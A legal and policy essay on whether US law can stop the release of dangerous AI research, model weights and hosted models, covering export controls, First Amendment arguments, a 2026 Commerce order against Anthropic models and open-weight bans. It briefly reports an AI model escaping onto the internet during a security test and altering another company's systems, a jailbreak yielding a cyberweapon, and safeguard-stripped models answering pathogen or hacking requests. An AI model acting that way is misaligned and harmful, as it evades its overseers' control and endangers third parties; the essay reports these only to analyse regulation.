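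The bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November, Landes reports, but the bill was still in committee and will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he thinks might attract Republican votes. Such a bill could still depend on how Congress defines that kind of AI, which the current bill does not define, according to Reason.

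Casar also wants to stop AI from becoming able to develop biochemical weapons. One way would be to restrict hazardous biological data, such as results showing which mutations help a virus spread. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech, so a ban on publishing the data would be harder to defend than a rule about what a company may use to train a model. Neither would remove data that scientists around the world have already downloaded.

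### A recipe from four published methods

An invented example shows how the questions work together. Four public papers each describe a method for training AI models, and none of the methods is dangerous alone. An independent researcher who has never had access to government secrets works out that applying the methods in a certain order to a freely available model would probably give the model a seriously harmful ability. Nobody has described this combination before. She has not tested it, and she wants to publish it so that developers can prepare defences.

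No current federal secrecy law clearly covers her. The recipe contains no nuclear data, and she has not applied for a patent. It might relate to the national defence in the broad sense of *Gorin*, but she took it from open papers that nobody tried to guard, as Heine took his information from magazines and catalogues. The export rules exclude a paper she makes freely available and a manuscript she sends to a journal intending to publish it. She would need to be more careful about sending the recipe to a colleague abroad if she had decided to keep it confidential.

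The recipe is not public, even though the four papers are. The government could fairly argue that it adds something useful, because it tells readers which papers to combine and in what order. How much it adds depends on how soon somebody else would work out the same steps. Zhang and Henderson already worry about AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research. If a widely available model could produce the same recipe on request, a ban on her paper would achieve little.

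On these facts, a court should refuse an injunction. Congress has not authorised one, and the government cannot show that an untested recipe will surely cause harm, because readers would still have to make it work and then decide to use it. A judge might nevertheless stop publication for a few days while considering the matter, as happened to the students in the Boston transit card case. The writer would have to obey that order while she challenged it, even if she was confident of winning.

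A later prosecution should fail too, because she published to warn people, had no criminal purpose and did not know of any reader who planned an attack. Even if someone eventually misused the recipe and so showed it was dangerous, that would not prove she had intended the crime.

### Changing one fact

If the researcher tests the recipe and reports that it works, she adds a fact that none of the four papers contained and removes a reader's main doubt. Her report would give the government better evidence of danger, especially if she also published the exact settings. But there would still be no statute authorising an injunction, and the government would still have to show that the harm was immediate.

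If Congress had passed a research classification law, the government could rely on that statute, but it would still need to identify what her paper added to the other four and prove that publication met Stewart's test. A finding that her topic belonged to a classified category should not be enough, because it would not show how likely her readers were to cause harm.

The result would change more if she knew that a reader planned a crime. Suppose a man tells her he plans to use the recipe to make a biological weapon for a terrorist attack, and she emails it to him. Prosecutors could argue that she gave him information about making a weapon of mass destruction, which the federal bomb-making statute forbids when the sender knows of such a plan. They would have to persuade the court that instructions for training a model count as instructions for making the weapon. If he planned to break into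 computers instead, that statute would probably not apply, and prosecutors would need to prove conspiracy or aiding and abetting. That would be difficult if she had no agreement with him and did not want him to succeed.

The government would have its strongest case if she had once worked on a classified government AI project and agreed to submit her writing for review. She would then have to submit this paper if the agreement covered it, even though all her sources were public. If the project had used the same combination, the reviewers could treat the combination as classified until the government officially released it, because her paper might confirm that it worked. If the project had not used it, the reviewers might have nothing to cut, but she would still have to wait for their approval. An outsider who had read the same four papers could publish the recipe without anyone's approval.

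## Applying the tests to model weights before release

Suppose an American company trains a model with a dangerous ability and plans to put the weights online for anyone to download. Until then, nobody else has the file, so the company cannot argue that the information is already public. Even if it used only published methods, someone who had read them all would still need the chips, data and money to train a similar model. A court order could also prevent the weights from spreading, because it would bind the only company with a copy.

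The government would still need a law that covers the release, and no federal statute requires a licence to publish model weights. If Congress passed such a statute, or an agency tried to use export law instead, the company would probably argue that the First Amendment protects the weights.

### Whether weights are speech

When the Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models in early 2024, civil-society groups and academics warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment, citing the 1990s cases on encryption code. Rozenshtein (2024) disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argued that programmers write source code partly for one another, while weights mainly control what a machine does. He printed a short program for building a toy model next to some of the model's weights. Anyone who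 knows the basics of the programming language can follow the program, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean by reading them.

Rozenshtein also rejected the idea that a file is speech because people can learn from studying it, citing a criticism by Orin Kerr that the Third Circuit later used against *Junger*. But he allowed two exceptions. First, a ban on sharing weights might stop people from using a model at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would stop people from playing it, and those users may have rights of their own. He thought this would seldom matter, because most people use models that run on a company's servers. Second, if someone released weights to protest AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

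A few months later, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield defended a California bill, SB 1047, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The bill, which the governor later vetoed, would have made developers of the most powerful models either certify that they had reasonably ruled out extremely hazardous abilities or take precautions against misuse. The three argued that weights almost never express anyone's ideas, because a training process produces them automatically and nobody can read them. Leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin working out what happens inside a medium-sized model.

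The three authors expected a court to apply intermediate scrutiny even if it found some expression in weights, because the bill restricted what models could do. They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

Paradis (2024) took the opposite view of language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He considers their weights data rather than instructions, and says the data represent an enormous collection of human writing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive, even if algorithms do the curating. Developers decide which texts to train a model on and how much weight to give each, so Paradis would give their work the same protection.

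Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by noting that nobody can read the marks on a disc until a machine decodes them. He adds that a model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give very different answers from one trained on transcripts from MSNBC, its more liberal rival. Chinese developers remove politically sensitive material from their training data because that data shapes a model's answers. He does not think strict scrutiny would make regulation impossible, since the government has sometimes passed that test in national security cases.

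Paradis is right that an unreadable file can contain speech. But a disc only plays back the film recorded on it, while a model produces new text, much of which its developer never imagined. His argument works best against a law aimed at a model's opinions. If Congress banned models trained on certain newspapers, a court should treat the ban as censorship. The argument helps a company much less if its model can design a more contagious virus. The government would object to that ability just as strongly if the model had learned it from laboratory measurements instead of prose, and Paradis leaves models of that sort out of his argument.

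Later writers have mostly sided with Rozenshtein. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) argues that people do not use weights to communicate with one another, so spreading them is conduct rather than speech.

Whether the law can stop a release of model weights may depend on which court hears the case and who is releasing them. Under the Third Circuit's 2026 test for code, a company would have difficulty claiming that its weights are speech, because most people who download weights want to run the model. A scientist who shared a small model so that colleagues could study how it works would have a better claim. The Second Circuit treated even object code as speech in the DVD case, so a judge there might accept that weights are speech and then apply intermediate scrutiny, which a carefully written safety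 law could survive.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because a scheme without them could be struck down as soon as one court decided that weights were speech.

A government might instead restrict a model's outputs. In a 2024 law review article, Salib argues that these outputs are not protected speech in themselves, because no person is communicating through them. He would still give them some protection, as the law does for loudspeakers and other tools that help people speak. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold argues that outputs are speech, and that treating them that way is better than letting the government decide which outputs an AI may produce. The disagreement matters most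 for companies that run models for their customers, since a company that only publishes weights doesn't supply any outputs.

### The letter to Anthropic

The federal government has used its power over particular AI models once, against models whose weights the developer had no plans to publish. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers used both models over the internet and never received a copy of the weights. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign person use it, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

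Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without the usual rulemaking. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce cited two authorities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence for an item that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

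*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users a working cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. It also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce did not restrict, had the same problem.

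Two weeks later, in a second letter dated 26 June, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version for the general public.

On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing future models (The Indian Express, 2026, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026,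 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), although Congress had never given the department the job of approving AI models.

Anthropic negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued. Legion is a small California company that makes drafting software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reported that Legion filed its case in Washington on 23 June, called the harm "existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from sanctions.

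Legion asked for a preliminary injunction, but the government withdrew the directive a week later. Legion then dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a decision on whether the letter was lawful, and Commerce can send another like it. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, had said he was suing partly because the government might do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

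### Why hosted access is harder to control

If Anthropic sent the weights of Fable 5 to a laboratory in Paris, a court would readily call that an export. The laboratory would have the whole working model and could run it without Anthropic's help. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control, and the Harvard Law Review essay also says that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release of technology.

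A person in Paris who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights, source code or architecture. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the technology industry has relied on those opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

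The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, Commerce could argue that access to it amounts to a release.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to working backwards from object code to source code. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover object code. The mere chance of slow and difficult copying is therefore not enough to trigger the rule. This is a sound reading of the rule, although it doesn't show that distillation is harmless. Even if distillation justified some control, Commerce could have limited suspiciously heavy use instead of barring every foreigner.

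Commerce might also argue that some of the models' answers are themselves exports. For instance, instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could count as technology under the export rules. Rozenshtein finds this theory plausible but says it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the company's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items they would help anyone develop.

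The letter also went far beyond the regulation it cited, which concerns military intelligence in named countries. The letter's licence requirement applied to foreigners of every nationality, including Legion's developers in Canada. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for this.

One objection to the letter is weaker than the others. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the published exclusion, because that exclusion covers widely distributed software. But Anthropic had only let customers use its models and had not given them anything they could pass on.

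The published exclusion is the best defence for a company that wants to publish its weights, even though uploading the file clearly sends it abroad. An "is informed" letter would probably not override the exclusion, because it can add a licence requirement only for items the rules already cover. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule.

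Commerce could try to write an exception for weights into its exclusion for published information, as it has for encryption software and gun files. Releasing weights would then clearly be an export covered by the rules, and the company would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment. The government's export case is therefore stronger against open weights than against hosted models, but only if Commerce first changes its rules.

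### The unpublished review framework

The June letter came ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary system of review before release. Under the order, the National Security Agency sets a classified benchmark for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An earlier draft would have given the government access for 90 days instead of 30.

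In early August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details of its contents, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The White House refused to publish it. What outsiders know comes mostly from people whom the White House briefed. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects their accounts from the press:

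- The framework covers closed models with advanced abilities that could endanger national security, but it apparently defines neither "advanced" nor the danger clearly.
- During a 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access to it, and even the developer's employees face restrictions on using it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and selected "trusted partners" get the model before the public does.
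- The framework leaves out open models altogether.

The last point is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company that keeps its weights private can switch a model off, as Anthropic did within hours, but it cannot recall weights once it has published them. If these accounts are right, the federal review applies only to the models that are easier to withdraw.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework from four agencies in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. Rothrock supported the suit with a sworn statement that the government had never disclosed its criteria for suspending the models, restoring them or choosing the trusted partners. Rothrock wrote that a business can plan around strict rules, but only if it can see them.

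On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the seven-page framework itself, and 28 are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners. The only record the government listed about its legal authority was a draft executive order from May. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold the records.

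The government is withholding the framework and the messages about partners partly under the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information. But in August a White House official defended the secrecy by saying that the government need not broadcast things just because they are unclassified. A judge may want to know whether the framework was unclassified at that time and, if so, when the government classified it.

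Because the framework is voluntary, a company that agrees to a review has no order to challenge in court. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the framework a de facto licensing system. Courts can find that a nominally voluntary system is coercive in practice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that the practice was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

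A developer that relied on *Bantam Books* would need evidence that officials had threatened it. It could point to what happened to Anthropic in June, and to OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit its new models to vetted partners at the government's request. Neither event proves that the framework is coercive, since companies may have their own reasons to cooperate. The developer would also have to persuade the court that the First Amendment covers its model.

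### What a release licence would need

A licence for releasing weights should start with an act of Congress. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch powerful models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and define a process. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

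Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from existing systems, such as the certification of aircraft designs, the staged approval of drugs and the rules for preventing nuclear accidents. These systems are useful guides to testing, but they don't resolve a First Amendment objection, because aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants aren't speech. Staged approval also suits hosted models better than open weights. A company can give 100 customers access to a hosted model, watch what happens and then admit more. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can get them, so the officials would have to finish testing before release.

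The statute should define the dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. A limit based only on a model's size would be easier to apply, but it would cover harmless models and strengthen Paradis's argument. Officials must also apply the standard honestly. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would expect a court to reject a scheme if officials refused safety certificates without reading them or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. They would uphold a rule that required testers to try to get the model to design a new biological weapon, even if developers did not yet know how to make a model that passed.

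Some of the test questions could stay secret, because publishing them might help people misuse a model or help developers train one to pass. Developers should still be able to find out whether they need a licence. A classified benchmark may be acceptable in a voluntary programme, but if a law with penalties relied on one, companies would not know whether releasing a model was an offence.

The procedure should include the safeguards from *Freedman*, which are a fixed deadline, the burden of proof on the government and a prompt ruling by a judge. Thirty days for testing is probably reasonable, given the time the Second Circuit was willing to allow for secrecy orders in national security cases. The June letter had none of these safeguards. It set no end date, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had restricted them. A court that regarded weights as mere tools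 might not insist on the full *Freedman* procedure, but including it would put little burden on the government.

The government would also need evidence about the particular model, including what its release would add to what people can already download. If a rival had already published weights with the same ability, refusing the licence would achieve little. Officials would have to explain why a narrower measure would not work. A model that finds software flaws might justify a delay of several weeks while companies repair their systems. To refuse release permanently, the government should have to show a danger that waiting will not reduce, such as practical help in making a pathogen for which there is no vaccine.

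## Applying the tests to weights that have already been released

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a court order against the developer achieves little, because it does not reach the copies that other people have downloaded. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints. The government has to restrict someone other than the developer, such as the websites that store copies or the cloud companies that rent out computers to run them.

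### The export rule that exempted published weights

So far the US government has mostly not restricted published weights. In 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended monitoring open-weight models and gathering evidence about their risks instead of restricting them. It also suggested audits of the most capable closed models, because open models will probably have similar capabilities later.

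In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI chips and models. The rule added classification 4E091 to the export control list. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), this entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send those weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in certain allied countries.

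The rule exempted weights that met the export regulations' ordinary definition of "published", as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explained. The White House promised in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule would not inhibit the publication of open weights "in any way". A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to put them online for everyone. This difference followed from the exclusion for published material and probably spared the government a First Amendment lawsuit, although it looks backwards as a security measure.

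The threshold also depended on what other people had published. The rule did not cover a closed model if its training took fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open-weight model. Suppose a Chinese laboratory published an open-weight model that would take at least 3 × 10^26 operations to match. An American company could then have exported without a licence a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The National Law Review described this as letting the scale "float upwards".

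The moving threshold was a sensible response to futility, since a licence requirement does little good if foreigners can download a better model. But the number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A closed model with unusual skill at breaking into computers might have been exempt from the requirement because someone had published a model that was trained with more operations but lacked that skill.

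If a company trained a public model further and kept the result private, 4E091 applied only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The limit could be higher for the largest models. A small amount of extra training on dangerous material would therefore not have brought a model under 4E091.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But Commerce did not formally remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

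### The dispute over Chinese models

Lawfare reported that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, under a licence that lets anyone download and adapt it, the day after Commerce's June letter led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. US government evaluators called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. They also judged it comparable to an American model from about six months earlier, so it only partly replaced what Anthropic's customers had lost.

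In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Scientific American reported that K3 generally ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests. The White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Fable to build K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Singh reported in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies that illegally copied American models could face sanctions or be put on the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

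Other critics worry more about safety. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, cites government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This complaint calls for a different law from the complaint about copying, because whether a model was copied doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

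Anthropic and Nvidia, which have very different interests, both opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to restrict exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Nvidia signed an open letter with Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others against further restrictions on open models. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet.

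Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so its position is unsurprising. Anthropic's opposition is more surprising because it competes with those models and might have gained from a ban, although the measures it prefers would also slow its rivals.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea. But *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that open models should face the same tests as closed ones, and that the government should ban any model that fails. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to excuse it from testing.

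Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that other countries would take the lead in open models if American rules penalised them. The warning applies most strongly to rules that bind only American developers, because American businesses could switch to Chinese models.

China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). CNAS's October commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treats the draft export controls that followed as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

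### Publishing, hosting, selling and using

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which activity the law forbids.

A ban on publishing applies to whoever releases the weights. Moonshot, which is in China, has already released the weights for Kimi K3.

A ban on hosting applies to websites that store the file. MacCarthy points out that most people would get a model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls on open models, but it also argues that companies that provide access to models are often the best placed to act.

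Congress has used hosting companies this way before. A 2024 law forbade app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. The main justification was that the app could give China data on 170 million Americans. People can run Kimi K3 on their own machines without sending China any data, so the government would need a different justification, such as evidence that the model has a dangerous ability.

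Rules for cloud companies could affect people who already have the weights. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, which is too much for an ordinary computer, so most users have to rent suitable machines. But a cloud company would have to find out what its customers were running, and many customers pay for privacy. The rules also would not affect people who run models small enough for a laptop.

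A ban on sales or imports works better for products that need constant support. In 2024 Commerce barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States, but did not penalise people who kept using it. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but downloaded weights keep working. Semafor's technology editor argued that the government cannot stop software at the border and should strengthen its defences instead.

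The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company, as The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026) explains. Downloading a public file sends the company no controlled technology, so the list is less useful here than some reports suggest. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote that listing Chinese AI companies would effectively have banned American businesses from using their models without a licence. An American who uploads controlled designs to a model hosted in China may be exporting them, whether or not the model's developer is on the list.

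Sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with the developer at all. Someone who downloaded its weights might then claim the exemption for informational materials. The claim is stronger here than it was for Legion LegalTech, which only rented access to Anthropic's models, because published weights are a finished product that the user can keep. No court has decided whether the exemption covers published weights.

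A ban on use would apply even to a copy on an offline computer, but officials would struggle to detect that use. The technology writer Tony Peng objects that legitimate American companies would lose access to banned models while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some criminals still obtain them.

MacCarthy is right that a law can be useful without perfect enforcement, but its value depends on whose conduct is the problem. A ban would work fairly well against companies that use an unreliable model carelessly, because companies usually obey the law, but it would do much less against a terrorist who had saved a copy. R Street's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. Making a dangerous ability harder to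 use may help, particularly against people with little skill, but the government should have to show that those are the people it is worried about.

### What the government adopted in November

The new export rule that removed 4E091 restricts computing power but not published weights. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Commerce is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

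The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule departs from the export bureau's earlier guidance on remote computing, and that the remote access bill the bureau had supported has not become law.

Commerce also added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List in November because of the risk of advanced chips reaching unauthorised users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). None of them develops open-weight models. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but Commerce had not done so by June 2026, reportedly to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

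These measures could slow the training of future Chinese models, but they do not stop an American from downloading Kimi K3. They also show how a government might use chips to control models that are already public. The data centre rule covers anyone who holds the hardware, including foreign operators that did not import it. Commerce could try to bar those operators from running a particular dangerous model, although the doubts about its authority would be at least as serious.

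### An American copy of a foreign model

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has published the weights of a powerful model, and an American website puts up an identical copy. The site adds only a faster download and a second source in case the first disappears.

No current federal law clearly forbids a site from hosting the weights. The export rules treat them as published, so the site can offer them to readers in any country without a licence. Blacklisting the laboratory would not change that unless the site also sent the laboratory controlled goods or technology. Congress could pass a hosting ban like the TikTok law. A court might uphold the ban even if the weights were available elsewhere, as the Second Circuit did with the order against the DVD program in *Corley*.

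An order would achieve the most in the first hours after the release, or if the Chinese government had made the laboratory withdraw the original. Unlike the DVD program, which was short enough to print on a T-shirt, the weights take up more than a terabyte. Few people can store and distribute a file that large, so removing the main copies could keep it from many users. If the order came months later, while the laboratory was still offering the file, it would mainly send Americans to a foreign website. It might still discourage businesses from using the model, but that would be a weak reason to silence a publisher if a court treated the weights as speech.

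### A public model with a new dangerous ability

Suppose an American programmer trains the same public model on specialised data until it can give practical help in making a pathogen. The original weights are public, but the changes to them and the resulting ability are not. Until the programmer uploads the new version, it is much like any other unreleased model, and an order could still keep it from spreading.

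The case is different if the programmer only removes the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and MacCarthy notes that people can sometimes undo this training in minutes. He describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. If the original weights already contain the ability to give such answers, the altered version saves users only a little work, and an order against publishing it would prevent little harm.

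Current law is poorly suited to stopping the version with the new ability. The exclusion for published material would exempt it as soon as the programmer made it freely available. Classification 4E091 would not have applied, because it exempted published models and the extra training would probably have fallen far below the limit for private ones. Prosecutors could try the bomb-making statute if the programmer wanted someone to use the model in an attack, but a court would have to accept that a model counts as information about how to make a weapon.

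The government would have a better case if the new ability concerned nuclear weapons, and it could ask for an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. A programmer who deliberately added weapon designs to a model could hardly claim not to know they were there, whereas a company that had trained a model on general text might. The programmer would also find it harder to deny having "reason to believe" that a foreign country would benefit.

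If the programmer has already published the modified version, a quick order could still help while only a few people have it. The order should cover only that version, because the original is lawful and widely used. This limit makes the order fairer but harder to enforce. A website can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but a trivial change to the weights defeats the simplest checks. The programmer can also publish only the changes, in a much smaller file that users combine with the original weights.

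### A guide to making the modification

The programmer might instead write a guide that names the public model and explains what data to use and how to train on it. The model and the general training methods are already public, but the guide adds the particular choices that produce the dangerous ability. A guide that explains only how to remove safeguards may add nothing, because other people have already worked that out.

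A written guide is speech, and the law treats it much like the researcher's recipe from four published papers. Unless it contains nuclear weapons data, no secrecy statute or export rule clearly stops the author from publishing it. An injunction would probably fail because readers would still need data, computing power and a reason to cause harm. A later prosecution would depend on what the author intended or knew about a particular reader.

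The guide is more dangerous than similar instructions for a private model, because readers already have the weights. The weights' release also weakens the argument for a short delay to allow repairs, because Moonshot cannot repair the copies of Kimi K3 on other people's computers. A delay would help only if someone else could use the time, for instance if companies that sell synthetic DNA could improve their customer checks.

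An order would achieve the most if the author had not shown the guide to anyone and few people could work out the method on their own. Once the guide is circulating, removing the modified weights from American websites also becomes much less useful, because anyone with the original model, the right data and enough computing power can recreate the dangerous version.
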